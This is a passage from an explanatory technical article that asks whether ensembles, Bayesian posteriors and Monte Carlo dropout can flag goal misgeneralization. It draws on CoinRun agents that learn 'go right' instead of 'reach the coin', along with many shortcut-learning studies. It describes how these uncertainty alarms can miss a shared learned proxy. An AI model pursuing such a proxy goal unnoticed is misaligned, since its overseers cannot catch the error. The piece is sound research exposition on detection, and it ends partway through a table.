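Before training, the sum w_p + w_g has variance s_p² + s_g², and its covariance with the difference w_p − w_g is s_p² − s_g². The standard formula for a normal distribution with one known quantity then gives the posterior for the output on the conflict input:

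mean = (s_p² − s_g²) / (s_p² + s_g²)

variance = 4·s_p²·s_g² / (s_p² + s_g²)

The table keeps s_p at 1 and makes the goal progressively harder to learn.

| s_g | Mean output on the conflict input | Standard deviation | Distance of the correct answer, −1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 9.9 |

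With equal scales, the output is 0 ± 1.41, which favors neither right nor back, and the large spread would trigger an alarm. With scales of 1 and 0.1, the output is 0.98 ± 0.20. This is a confident prediction to go right, but the correct answer is about ten standard deviations away.

Before training, the model with scales 1 and 0.1 would have given 0 ± 1.00 on the same input, so the correct answer was only one standard deviation away. After training on entirely correct examples, it gave a wrong answer with little uncertainty. The prior keeps w_g close to zero and the data make the weights add up to 1, so w_p is close to 1. This calculation involves no approximation, so even exact Bayesian inference can give a wrong answer with little uncertainty when the prior already favours the proxy.

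The model also reproduces the difference between conflict inputs and shortcut-absent ones. When the proxy gives no recommendation, the input is (0, 1) and the output is w_g, which is 0.01 ± 0.10 when the scales are 1 and 0.1. If each model drawn from the posterior chooses a direction by the sign of its output, about 54% choose right and 46% choose back, which is a clear disagreement. On the conflict input, fewer than one model in a million chooses the correct direction.

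### What gradient descent does in the same model

In this model, ordinary training reaches the same result without computing a posterior. Suppose the network receives the two numbers already scaled, as s_p·x_p and s_g·x_g, and learns a multiplier for each, u_p and u_g, both starting at zero. The effective weights are w_p = s_p·u_p and w_g = s_g·u_g.

At each step, gradient descent changes each multiplier in proportion to the size of its input. The multipliers therefore always stay in the ratio s_p to s_g, which puts the effective weights in the ratio s_p² to s_g². Training ends when the weights add up to 1:

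w_p = s_p² / (s_p² + s_g²)

w_g = s_g² / (s_p² + s_g²)

With a scale of 1 for the proxy and 0.1 for the goal, each step increases the proxy's weight 100 times as much as the goal's. The weights end at about 0.99 and 0.01. The output on the conflict input is their difference, 0.98, which equals the posterior mean. Any run that starts from zero gets the same result regardless of the order of the examples, so an ensemble of such runs has zero spread, however many members it has.

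Members of a real ensemble start from random weights. If the multipliers start as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, training corrects only the part of the starting point that affects the training outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The ensemble then matches the exact posterior, with an output of 0.98 ± 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the output is 0.98 ± 0.02. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero, gradually removes the part that training would otherwise leave unchanged. The average output is the same in all these cases. The spread comes from the random starting weights, which is consistent with Young's proof that it can depend on their size.

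The illustration assumes that the proxy has the larger scale without explaining why, whereas a real network builds its features during training. With equal scales and a zero start, every copy of the linear model outputs 0 on the conflict input, so the copies agree but favor neither feature. Shah and colleagues' networks instead each relied on one of the equally easy features, and their predictions conflicted. However large the proxy's scale, the linear model still gives the goal a little weight, while their networks ignored the harder features completely. In CoinRun, the agent's own actions also determine which screens it sees, so an early habit of going right shapes its later training data, which cannot happen with the illustration's fixed list of examples.

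### How the prior settles what the data leave open

The prior plays the same role in nonlinear models. Suppose the only two candidate goals are "go right" and "reach the coin". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between them by how much better one explains the data than the other. On levels with the coin at the wall, both explain the data equally well, so prior odds of 99 to 1 for going right are still 99 to 1 after 100,000 such levels. When the two goals later conflict, the posterior gives going right a probability of 0.99. The mutual information is then 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 for even odds, and five models drawn from this posterior would all go right about 95% of the time.

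D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue more generally, in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection with detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their thought experiment has just two hypotheses, which give different answers everywhere. Data from a small region are enough to identify the correct one, which removes uncertainty everywhere, even in regions without data. The confidence is justified there too, so a lack of uncertainty doesn't mean that an input resembles the training data.

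One study used infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference, to rule out approximation errors. With a well-known prior that assumes outputs are similar only at nearby inputs, uncertainty was low near the data and rose further away. With the priors that common network designs imply, uncertainty was much less closely related to distance from the data. In a test with handwritten digits, the most uncertain new digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing.

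They also suggest that generalizing well may trade off against being uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted repeating data with both the nearby-inputs prior and a prior that assumes repetition. The repetition prior roughly halved the squared error on new data from the same range, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. To extend a pattern confidently, a model must be certain about inputs it has not seen. This helps if the pattern continues, but an agent that confidently extends the pattern "the reward is always on the right" ignores the coin.

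Repeatedly training ordinary networks is almost like drawing from such a posterior, according to Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples at each training step. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network for each experiment, and counted two copies as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. How often training produced each function correlated strongly with an estimate of that function's posterior probability. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found much the same on small logical functions.

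Mingard and colleagues considered only functions that fit the training data perfectly, so any differences in posterior probability between them come from the prior. These differences spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of the functions held most of the posterior probability, and training usually found those same functions, which were simple and mostly accurate. If training is this concentrated, adding members to an ensemble mostly produces more copies of the same few functions. However, the test sets resembled the training data, so the experiments don't directly show how concentrated the answers would be on conflict inputs.

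Researchers differ on where the bias comes from. Shah and colleagues describe it as a tendency of standard training procedures. Mingard and colleagues attribute it mainly to the network's design, because even random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. The difference probably matters little to someone building an ensemble, since retraining with a new seed keeps both the design and the procedure.

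A Bayesian neural network can also produce plenty of spread, which can do harm. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The weights on those pixels never affect a training output, so nearly exact Bayesian inference leaves them as random as in the prior, while ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives them to zero. If noise later appears in the corners, the Bayesian network multiplies it by random weights, and the ordinary network ignores it. The same happens whenever some inputs are a fixed combination of others during training, as when a proxy always equals the goal.

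On pixelated photographs, a nearly exact Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and an ordinary one 69%, although the Bayesian network had been more than 5 percentage points better on normal photographs. Izmailov and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy with a prior that allows little variation in directions the training data doesn't cover. The prior works by removing spread in the predictions, which is sensible when the new variation is noise. But when the new variation is a coin in a different place, an alarm based on uncertainty would need that spread.

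### Agreement without a shortcut

Networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road system. These networks use message passing, in which each point repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours.

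On eight datasets, the networks in an ensemble of five hardly disagreed, and using ten made no difference. In classification tasks, an ensemble gave less than 1% more probability to the correct labels than a single network did, whereas the usual gain in image recognition is about 20%. In tasks with numerical answers, the gain was typically about 5%, and 14% at best. Vieira and colleagues call this "epistemic collapse". The members computed almost the same function but seem to have had quite different weights, because averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member.

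The agreement persisted when the networks became less accurate. For two datasets, the researchers trained the networks on points in sparsely linked neighbourhoods and tested them on points in dense ones. On one dataset, the share of the variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but the ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed below 3%.

Vieira and colleagues explain this agreement by the way message passing smooths predictions across a graph, not by a shortcut, and they planted none in these datasets. All members fit the labelled points, so they agree there. Since predictions change little from one point to its neighbour, the gap between any member and the ensemble average also changes little. The gap therefore stays small except at points with poor connections to labelled ones. They prove a bound of this kind for tasks that make a prediction at each point. They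 illustrate it on a chain of 100 points, where members without message passing disagree freely between the labelled points, while members with many layers of it barely disagree.

The study shows that a built-in preference for certain functions can by itself make networks agree, as the prior does in the two-weight model, and that this agreement can mislead. It is not evidence that networks share proxies. In one test, the networks predicted traffic speeds on a road network, and the researchers scored them with a measure that penalizes confident errors (lower is better). A single network scored 2.51 and an ensemble of five scored 2.39, both worse than the 1.37 scored by a constant guess based on the average and spread of the training data. A Bayesian version of the same type of network scored 1.32, so message passing limits useful uncertainty estimates but does not rule them out.

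## Monte Carlo dropout as many samples from one trained network

Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids this by getting all its predictions from a single trained network, so they all depend on what that network learned. If it learned a proxy, there is no separately trained network that might have learned something else.

### The procedure and its Bayesian reading

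A designer trains the CoinRun agent with dropout, which switches off each unit with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate, and scales up the remaining units to keep the average signal the same. The designer then leaves dropout on and runs the same screen through the network T times. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty.

The T passes can replace ensemble members in any disagreement score, including mutual information. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their graphs, but found that about 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

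Gal and Ghahramani also justified the procedure in Bayesian terms by showing that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, often chosen so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and a deep one stacks several of them. Under this Bayesian interpretation, each pass is a draw from the approximate posterior, and the spread of the draws estimates epistemic uncertainty.

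Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, dispute this. They point out that every sample consists of the same trained weights with some set to zero. A model with ten weights has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such versions, and they listed all of them for a small curve-fitting problem. None matched the true curve, although the model could represent it exactly, so the dropout approximation gave it zero probability.

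They also object that the dropout distribution always has many separate peaks, whose positions come from zeroing weights rather than from the data. When the true posterior has two peaks, dropout cannot represent both properly. In CoinRun, a designer would want to see two peaks, one at "go right" and the other at "reach the coin", but zeroing some weights of a network that goes right is unlikely to produce a network that looks for coins.

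### What switching units off can change

Each pass uses a thinned copy of the trained network. Thinning can weaken a learned feature and may expose another that the first had outweighed, but it can't add a feature that the network never represented.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent chooses between going right and going back, and goes right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The logit z is the sum of the contributions from the last layer of hidden units. When the way to the right is open, the proxy gives a logit of 4, so the agent goes right with probability 0.98.

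If 100 units carry the proxy equally, each contributes 0.04. With a dropout rate of one half, each contributes either 0.08 or nothing, so the logit still averages 4 and its standard deviation is

0.08 × √(100 × ½ × ½) = 0.4

About 95% of passes give a logit between 3.2 and 4.8, or a probability between 0.96 and 0.99. The mutual information is about 0.001 nats.

If only four units carry the proxy, each contributes either 2 or 0, and the standard deviation rises to 2. The probability of going right ranges from 0.5, when all four units are dropped, to almost 1. No pass favours going back, because removing positive contributions cannot make the sum negative. The passes still differ enough to give a mutual information of about 0.08 nats, which could be mistaken for a useful warning.

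The spread is also the same on training inputs and conflict inputs. If no unit carries any information about the coin, the four proxy units respond identically to a screen with the coin at the right-hand wall and a screen with the coin just behind the agent. Any threshold on the spread low enough to flag the second screen therefore flags the first just as often.

A weak representation of the coin helps a little. Suppose 25 more units respond to the coin, each shifting the logit by 0.04 towards it. They raise the logit to 5 on the training screen and lower it to 3 on the conflict screen. The logit's standard deviation is 0.45 on both, because removing a contribution of −0.04 changes the sum by as much as removing one of +0.04. The probabilities spread more on the conflict screen because they are less extreme there, but a single pass without dropout would already reveal the fall in probability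 from 0.99 to 0.95.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the spread for a simple linear network of this kind after training. When the number of units K is large and the dropout rate is d, their result is close to

standard deviation = output × √(d / ((1 − d) × K))

The formula gives 0.4 for the example with 100 units. It does not depend on the amount of training data or the noise in it, so more data would not reduce the spread. Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with a network of 500 units that learned to predict numbers averaging 10. Making the numbers ten times as scattered raised the variance of the network's output from 0.058 to only 0.076, while raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 raised it to 0.214.

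Larger, nonlinear networks behaved similarly. In one test, a network had to learn a constant answer from noisy examples. When its last layer had a bias, a term that dropout never switches off, the network stored the whole answer there and the spread disappeared. An agent that should go right on nearly every screen could store part of that preference in its last-layer bias too.

Ordinary image classifiers show the same contrast between thinned copies and separate networks. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and used dropout to sample thinned copies of each. The copies' predictions stayed close to those of the original network. Networks trained from other random starts made clearly different predictions at similar accuracy. That is a good reason to prefer an ensemble, but it doesn't show that the separate networks relied on different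 features. Shah and colleagues' networks also had different random starts, and all learned the same easy feature.

### Gaps in the data and distance from the boundary

Dropout can miss unfamiliar inputs, which uncertainty estimates are supposed to detect. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network on an artificial curve. They trained each model on 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the range. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed roughly constant.

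The same thing happened in two dimensions, where the training data surrounded an empty region. The dropout network made large errors in that region, but the spread of its predictions did not increase. Pooling dropout predictions from networks with different seeds produced more uncertainty where data were missing, because the networks differed most there. But this requires several training runs, which dropout was meant to avoid.

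These results seem to conflict with Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide test, in which the spread grew far beyond the data. The type of unit probably explains part of the difference. Their spread kept growing in a network whose units have no upper limit on their output, but stayed bounded in one whose units level off. Verdoja and Kyrki's formula may explain this, since larger signals produce a larger spread when dropout removes some of them. Signals may well grow far outside the data, but they need not grow inside a gap in the data. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks on simple problems and call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method completely.

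An earlier study shows more directly where dropout is confident. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, trained models only on handwritten zeros and ones. They then tested them on mixtures of the form

t × (image of a 1) + (1 − t) × (image of a 0)

with t running from −1 to 2. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two digits. Values outside that range exaggerate one digit and subtract the other, which gives images unlike anything in the training set.

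All the methods were uncertain about an even blend. Outside the range from 0 to 1, the Gaussian process was uncertain again, but dropout was confident. A Bayesian network trained with a more accurate method was confident there too, so better inference alone didn't solve the problem. In a simpler test with two clusters of points, dropout was also uncertain near the boundary between the classes and confident far from it, even where there were no data.

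A conflict input with a clear shortcut can likewise lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, where dropout is confident. Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of the average prediction, and a score based only on disagreement could not have been higher than that entropy on these inputs.

### Confident errors in cough detection

A recent test on sound recordings gave an even less favourable result. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, ran an existing cough detector 20 times per recording with dropout on. Their test set had 12,161 recordings of coughs, speech, breathing and background noise. Average entropy was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones, the opposite of what useful uncertainty estimates should show.

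Discarding the most uncertain half of the predictions therefore lowered accuracy, from 78.2% on all the recordings to 60.4% on the remaining half. The part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between passes was close to zero for both right and wrong predictions. Solkhan and colleagues conclude that many of the errors were stable across passes and so produced no disagreement.

A shortcut may have caused these errors, but the researchers did not test which features the detector used. One person listened to 186 false alarms and found that about 61% involved speech, mostly people saying letters or counting. A detector that had learned to treat any short burst of sound as a cough would make such mistakes. The researchers attribute the false alarms to speech that resembles coughing and to unfamiliar sounds.

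Another of their results makes the reversed entropy harder to interpret. They recalibrated the detector by dividing its logits by 8.57 and lowering its decision threshold from 0.7 to 0.54. Keeping the most confident half of the recalibrated predictions raised accuracy by more than 11 points over the original detector. Dividing the logits by a single number does not change how two-way predictions rank by confidence, so something else, perhaps the averaging over dropout passes or the new threshold, must explain why this ranking helped when the entropy ranking did harm. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about dropout in general. The near-zero disagreement is more relevant here because it is what we would expect from the illustration with 100 units.

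Solkhan and colleagues had more success measuring how far each recording's internal representation was from those of correctly detected coughs, which does not depend on disagreement. Given one false alarm and one real detection, this distance was larger for the false alarm about 86% of the time. However, a threshold tuned on one half of the data worked badly on the other half. The method also depends on what the network represents, so it could miss a moved coin if the agent's representation ignores coins.

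### Where dropout does flag unfamiliar inputs

Dropout detects some unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues' network, trained only on zeros and ones, had an average entropy of 0.02 to 0.04 on those digits and 0.33 to 0.50 on the digits from 2 to 9. A threshold between these ranges would flag many of the new digits. Dropout worked less well on photographs in the same study, where a network trained on CIFAR-10 confidently classified many pictures of things outside its ten categories.

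Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in steps and ran each image through a network 100 times. The network classified the first images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Around the points where the classification changed, the scores for the different digits varied so much between passes that their ranges overlapped.

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* reports a similar partial success.

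In that 2025 paper, researchers trained a network with dropout on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network's uncertainty score was higher for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 test image about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Dropout sometimes beats deep ensembles. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared methods for detecting unfamiliar brain signals in systems that respond to imagined movements. Dropout did better than every other method across the datasets, and its lead over deep ensembles was statistically significant. So the greater variety of separately trained networks doesn't guarantee better detection on every task.

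The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. In a test on diabetic eye disease, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) used dropout to decide which predictions to withhold. The entropy of the average prediction scored 0.249 and mutual information scored 0.425, where lower is better. The paper attributes the difference to uncertainty within each pass, which carried useful information that mutual information leaves out.

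None of these tests set a learned shortcut against the intended feature, as a CoinRun level with a moved coin can.

Dropout is used despite its weaknesses mainly because it needs fewer computing resources than an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data, but still describe it as a widely used baseline and a lightweight option when resources are limited. A designer stores one network instead of five and can often apply dropout to an existing network. However, the savings are mostly in training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that dropout usually needs many passes per input to produce sufficiently varied samples, which can be a problem for an agent that has to choose an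 action many times a second.

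## When models trained on shortcuts do disagree

Separately trained networks sometimes learn different features. Several studies have found models that perform similarly on ordinary tests but disagree on other inputs, so disagreement within an ensemble can sometimes reveal a shortcut.

### Copies that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and changed only the random seed. The copies averaged about 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its score on pixelated ones.

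A second test measured disagreement directly, using ordinary photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. The copies were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet, at 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so they made about the same number of mistakes there, but often different mistakes.

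An alarm based on two copies would therefore fire much more often on ObjectNet, but it would still miss many errors. Two copies agreed on 49% of the pictures and could both be right on at most 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer to at least 23%. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier first trained on 300 million other images. It was right on 52% of ObjectNet, twice the smaller classifier's accuracy, and its copies disagreed on 25%, so two copies still shared a wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures.

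A test of BERT, a language model, comes closer to revealing which features a network uses than tests with pixelated images or odd camera angles do. The researchers trained BERT from five different seeds, then trained each version 20 more times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. Each model then rated how similar a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", was to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". A model that ignores gender should give both pairs the same rating. Instead, the gap between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession, and that correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed.

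The largest pattern of disagreement among 20 models from one version of BERT lined up with this stereotype at its extremes. The models split over sentences that paired a man with "receptionist" or "nurse", or a woman with "mechanic". Disagreement did flag these sentences, which are much like conflict inputs. But even the lowest correlation was 0.3, so every model seems to have used the stereotype to some degree, and disagreement does not reveal that shared reliance.

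A simpler example from the same study shows where such differences come from. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of roughly

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.1 a day fits a five-day illness with β = 0.3, and it fits a ten-day illness with β = 0.2 equally well. In the standard model the five-day illness peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day illness with about 15%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early data from many starting values of D and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution also changed the spread of the forecasts. The disagreement correctly warns that the data leave something open, but its size depends on the starting values, as in the two-weight illustration.

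*PolyPythias* (2025) reports much more stability across fifty training runs of language models. On four ordinary tests, only two runs stood out from others of the same size, and both had spikes in their training error. This is consistent with the BERT result, because D'Amour and colleagues' models also matched on ordinary tests.

### Digits without their colour

Wimmer and colleagues planted a shortcut in their training data and linked it to strong disagreement between models. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and assigned them the colours red, green and blue respectively. They coloured the digits in 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training images and left the rest black and white. In another version, they coloured only a single pixel in the corner of each coloured image. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on black-and-white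 zeros, a digit that none of the networks had seen.

When 95% or 100% of the training images were coloured, the networks gave conflicting predictions on the zeros, each with almost full confidence. Mutual information was close to its maximum, and the average entropy of the individual networks was close to zero. Ensembles trained without a shortcut gave a wide range of scores on the same zeros, and few images produced full disagreement. Zeros were a new digit for every ensemble, so an alarm based on disagreement would have worked better for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

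The networks disagreed because the shortcut was absent. White is usually stored in images as equal amounts of red, green and blue. A network that has learned a separate response to each colour would probably produce all three responses to white, and small random differences in training would determine which was strongest. The networks' predictions may have been confident because training on a perfectly predictive cue had led them to give extreme probabilities.

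It is harder to tell how typical the near-maximal scores were. Wimmer and colleagues report full disagreement on virtually all the zeros when every training image was coloured, but their graphs include only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence. Three networks that each picked a class at random would all differ on about 22% of images, which is enough to fill such a graph. Random picks would still produce some disagreement on 89% of images, so a moderately sensitive alarm would fire on most of the zeros whether or not the near-maximal scores were typical.

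The networks were also tested on black-and-white digits from the classes they had trained on. They classified 97% of these correctly when trained without a shortcut, 95% when half the training images were coloured, 67% when 95% of the images were coloured, and 41% when all were. Guessing would give 33%. Disagreement was generally weaker on these digits than on the zeros, probably because the networks had also learned something about shape. When all the training images were coloured, disagreement was still high, at least among the least confident predictions.

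Networks can still agree when the shortcut is missing. When every training image had the coloured pixel, the networks disagreed about the zeros at first but began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues describe this as a sort of collapse but don't explain it. The networks may all have come to treat a black corner as a sign of the same class.

Their caveat that all members may share one shortcut matters most for inputs where colour and digit conflict, such as a blue 2, but they did not test any. Three networks that follow colour should all confidently put a blue 2 in the class for digits 7 to 9.

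### Conflict inputs with one dominant cue

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did test conflict inputs in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained three very different types of network, each from 10 random starts, on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. The test images mixed the cues, for example by giving a shape from one class the colour of another.

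All three types followed colour on nearly 100% of the test images, and the results varied little between starts. If each of two networks follows colour on 99% of images, they must give the same answer on at least 98%. An ensemble would then show almost no disagreement, even though the training data supported four rules equally well. When the researchers left colour out of the comparison, the networks mostly used size instead.

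Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to simplicity, reasoning much as Mingard and colleagues do. The contrast was less extreme with photographs of faces, where the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age. Those three cues together didn't fully account for the networks' success in training, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

### Maze agents with different preferences

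Reinforcement learning agents can disagree too. In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They generally chose the gem, which suggested that they had learned colour instead of shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the test was flawed because shrinking the picture for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

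They built a smaller maze where both objects stayed visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. In the main experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set both their starting weights and their training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random took about 96, so it was easy to tell whether an agent was still competent.

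With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and a few had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent.

The agents disagree mainly because of how they receive colour. A screen image reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line using either of those grids. If it uses only the red grid, a green line is almost invisible to it and it goes to the gem. If it uses the green grid, it can see both objects and may prefer the line.

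Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents in mazes with a black background. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. The colour grid is therefore a large part of the cause, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which looks more like a preference for shape.

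Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preferences and episode lengths but did not compute an uncertainty score. An ensemble drawn from their first 100 agents would probably disagree little about the red line and a lot about the green one, at least where the routes to the two objects diverge. A designer who tried only the red line could easily conclude that all the agents had learned the same thing. If the designer had wanted lines, the agents that chose the green line would appear to have learned the intended goal, but many of them may have been using the green grid instead.

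Some agents behaved very unusually. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying fully competent. A random ensemble of five of these agents would include it about 1% of the time. If new training runs produced such an agent at the same rate, one in 512, an ensemble would need about 355 members for an even chance of including one.

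Even researchers who know the environment well can fail to predict a split. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line against a black background to behave alike, because the line appears in only one of the three grids. These agents split about evenly when given a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach objects in three colours and four shapes. Shape tended to influence the agents' later choices more than colour did, with crosses having the strongest influence and black the weakest. They used only one seed for each training sequence, so their results don't show how often agents retrained on the same sequence would disagree.

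Their mathematical model of these preferences gives each feature a scale for how readily an agent learns to value it. In the simplest form of the model, values start at zero and the agent doesn't confuse features. Training on a coloured shape then divides the value between colour and shape in proportion to the squares of their scales. Gradient descent followed the same rule in the two-weight illustration. If shape's scale is three times colour's, shape gets 90% of the value and colour gets 10%.

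### The chance that an ensemble splits

Suppose each training run learns feature A with probability p and feature B with probability 1 − p, and the runs are independent. All M members of an ensemble learn A with probability pᴹ, and all learn B with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. Otherwise the ensemble contains both, so

chance of a split = 1 − pᴹ − (1 − p)ᴹ

| Chance p of learning A | 5 members | 10 members | 50 members |
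|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 10% | 39% |

If training is equally likely to produce a model that learns either of two features, an ensemble of five will nearly always include both kinds. If 99% of runs learn the same proxy, an ensemble needs 299 members for a 95% chance of including one that learned something else. The CoinRun agents went right whatever their seed, which suggests that a high share of runs learn the same proxy in that game.

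One disagreeing agent is enough to produce a strong signal. If four agents give going right a probability of 0.98 and the fifth gives it 0.02, the mutual information is about 0.42 nats, compared with 0.58 for a three-to-two split. Going right still has the higher average probability, so the disagreement helps only if the designer acts on it.

The table gives the chance for each ensemble, not for each input. An ensemble of five with p = 0.9 has a 59% chance that all its members learned the same feature. If they did, they won't disagree on any clear conflict between the two features, however many levels they play. Agreement among five members is also weak evidence that retraining would always give the same result. Even if 45% of runs learned something else, all five would still learn the more common feature about 5% of the time.

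The value of p depends on the training data, including data that don't directly show which rule is correct. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In every training question, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules conflict on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question starts with "Does", but the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't".

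The models also practised copying statements, and only these statements varied between training sets. All 50 random seeds failed to learn the correct rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but the models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had one. With a mixture, the runs that settled on a rule scored either 100% or 0% on the conflict sentences. Two models with opposite scores contradict each other on every such sentence, so an ensemble containing both would show clear uncertainty there. Yet every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions, whatever its training mixture.

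In some runs, accuracy on conflict sentences kept swinging throughout training while ordinary accuracy stayed stable. Qin and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two rules. Two copies of the model saved at different times during such a run could therefore disagree, even though they share a random seed.

The size of the network matters as well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 networks trained to recognise properly nested brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed by counting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't properly nested.

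Two- and three-layer networks learned either to check nesting or to count brackets, depending on their settings and seed. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and all 60 trained with weight decay counted brackets. An ensemble of five such networks would wrongly accept most of the badly nested strings and show little disagreement. Weight decay also made the networks' behaviour more consistent, but it favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others. Adding weight decay to improve training could therefore remove some of the disagreement that an alarm needs, without making the correct rule more likely.

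The formula also assumes that the members are independent, which fails if they share an early stage of training. Suppose half of all pretrained models lead to feature A in 99% of later runs, and the other half lead to feature B equally often. Across all runs p is 0.5, so the formula predicts that five members will split 94% of the time, but five members built on the same pretrained model split only 5% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues found a milder version of this in a pronoun test, where models built on the same version of BERT tended to rely on gender to a similar degree. Brown and Young also found that agents kept valuing features from an earlier stage of training after learning a new goal.

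### What signal to expect

Whether an ensemble disagrees depends on the test input and on how easy the competing features are to learn. When features are equally easy, different members can come to rely on different ones, as happened with Shah and colleagues' slabs. The table gives the likely signal in each case, assuming the members are trained separately and each relies mainly on one feature.

| Test input | Features about equally easy | One feature much easier |
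|---|---|---|
| Conflict: the features point to different answers | Usually high disagreement, because members follow different features | Little disagreement, because members confidently follow the same shortcut |
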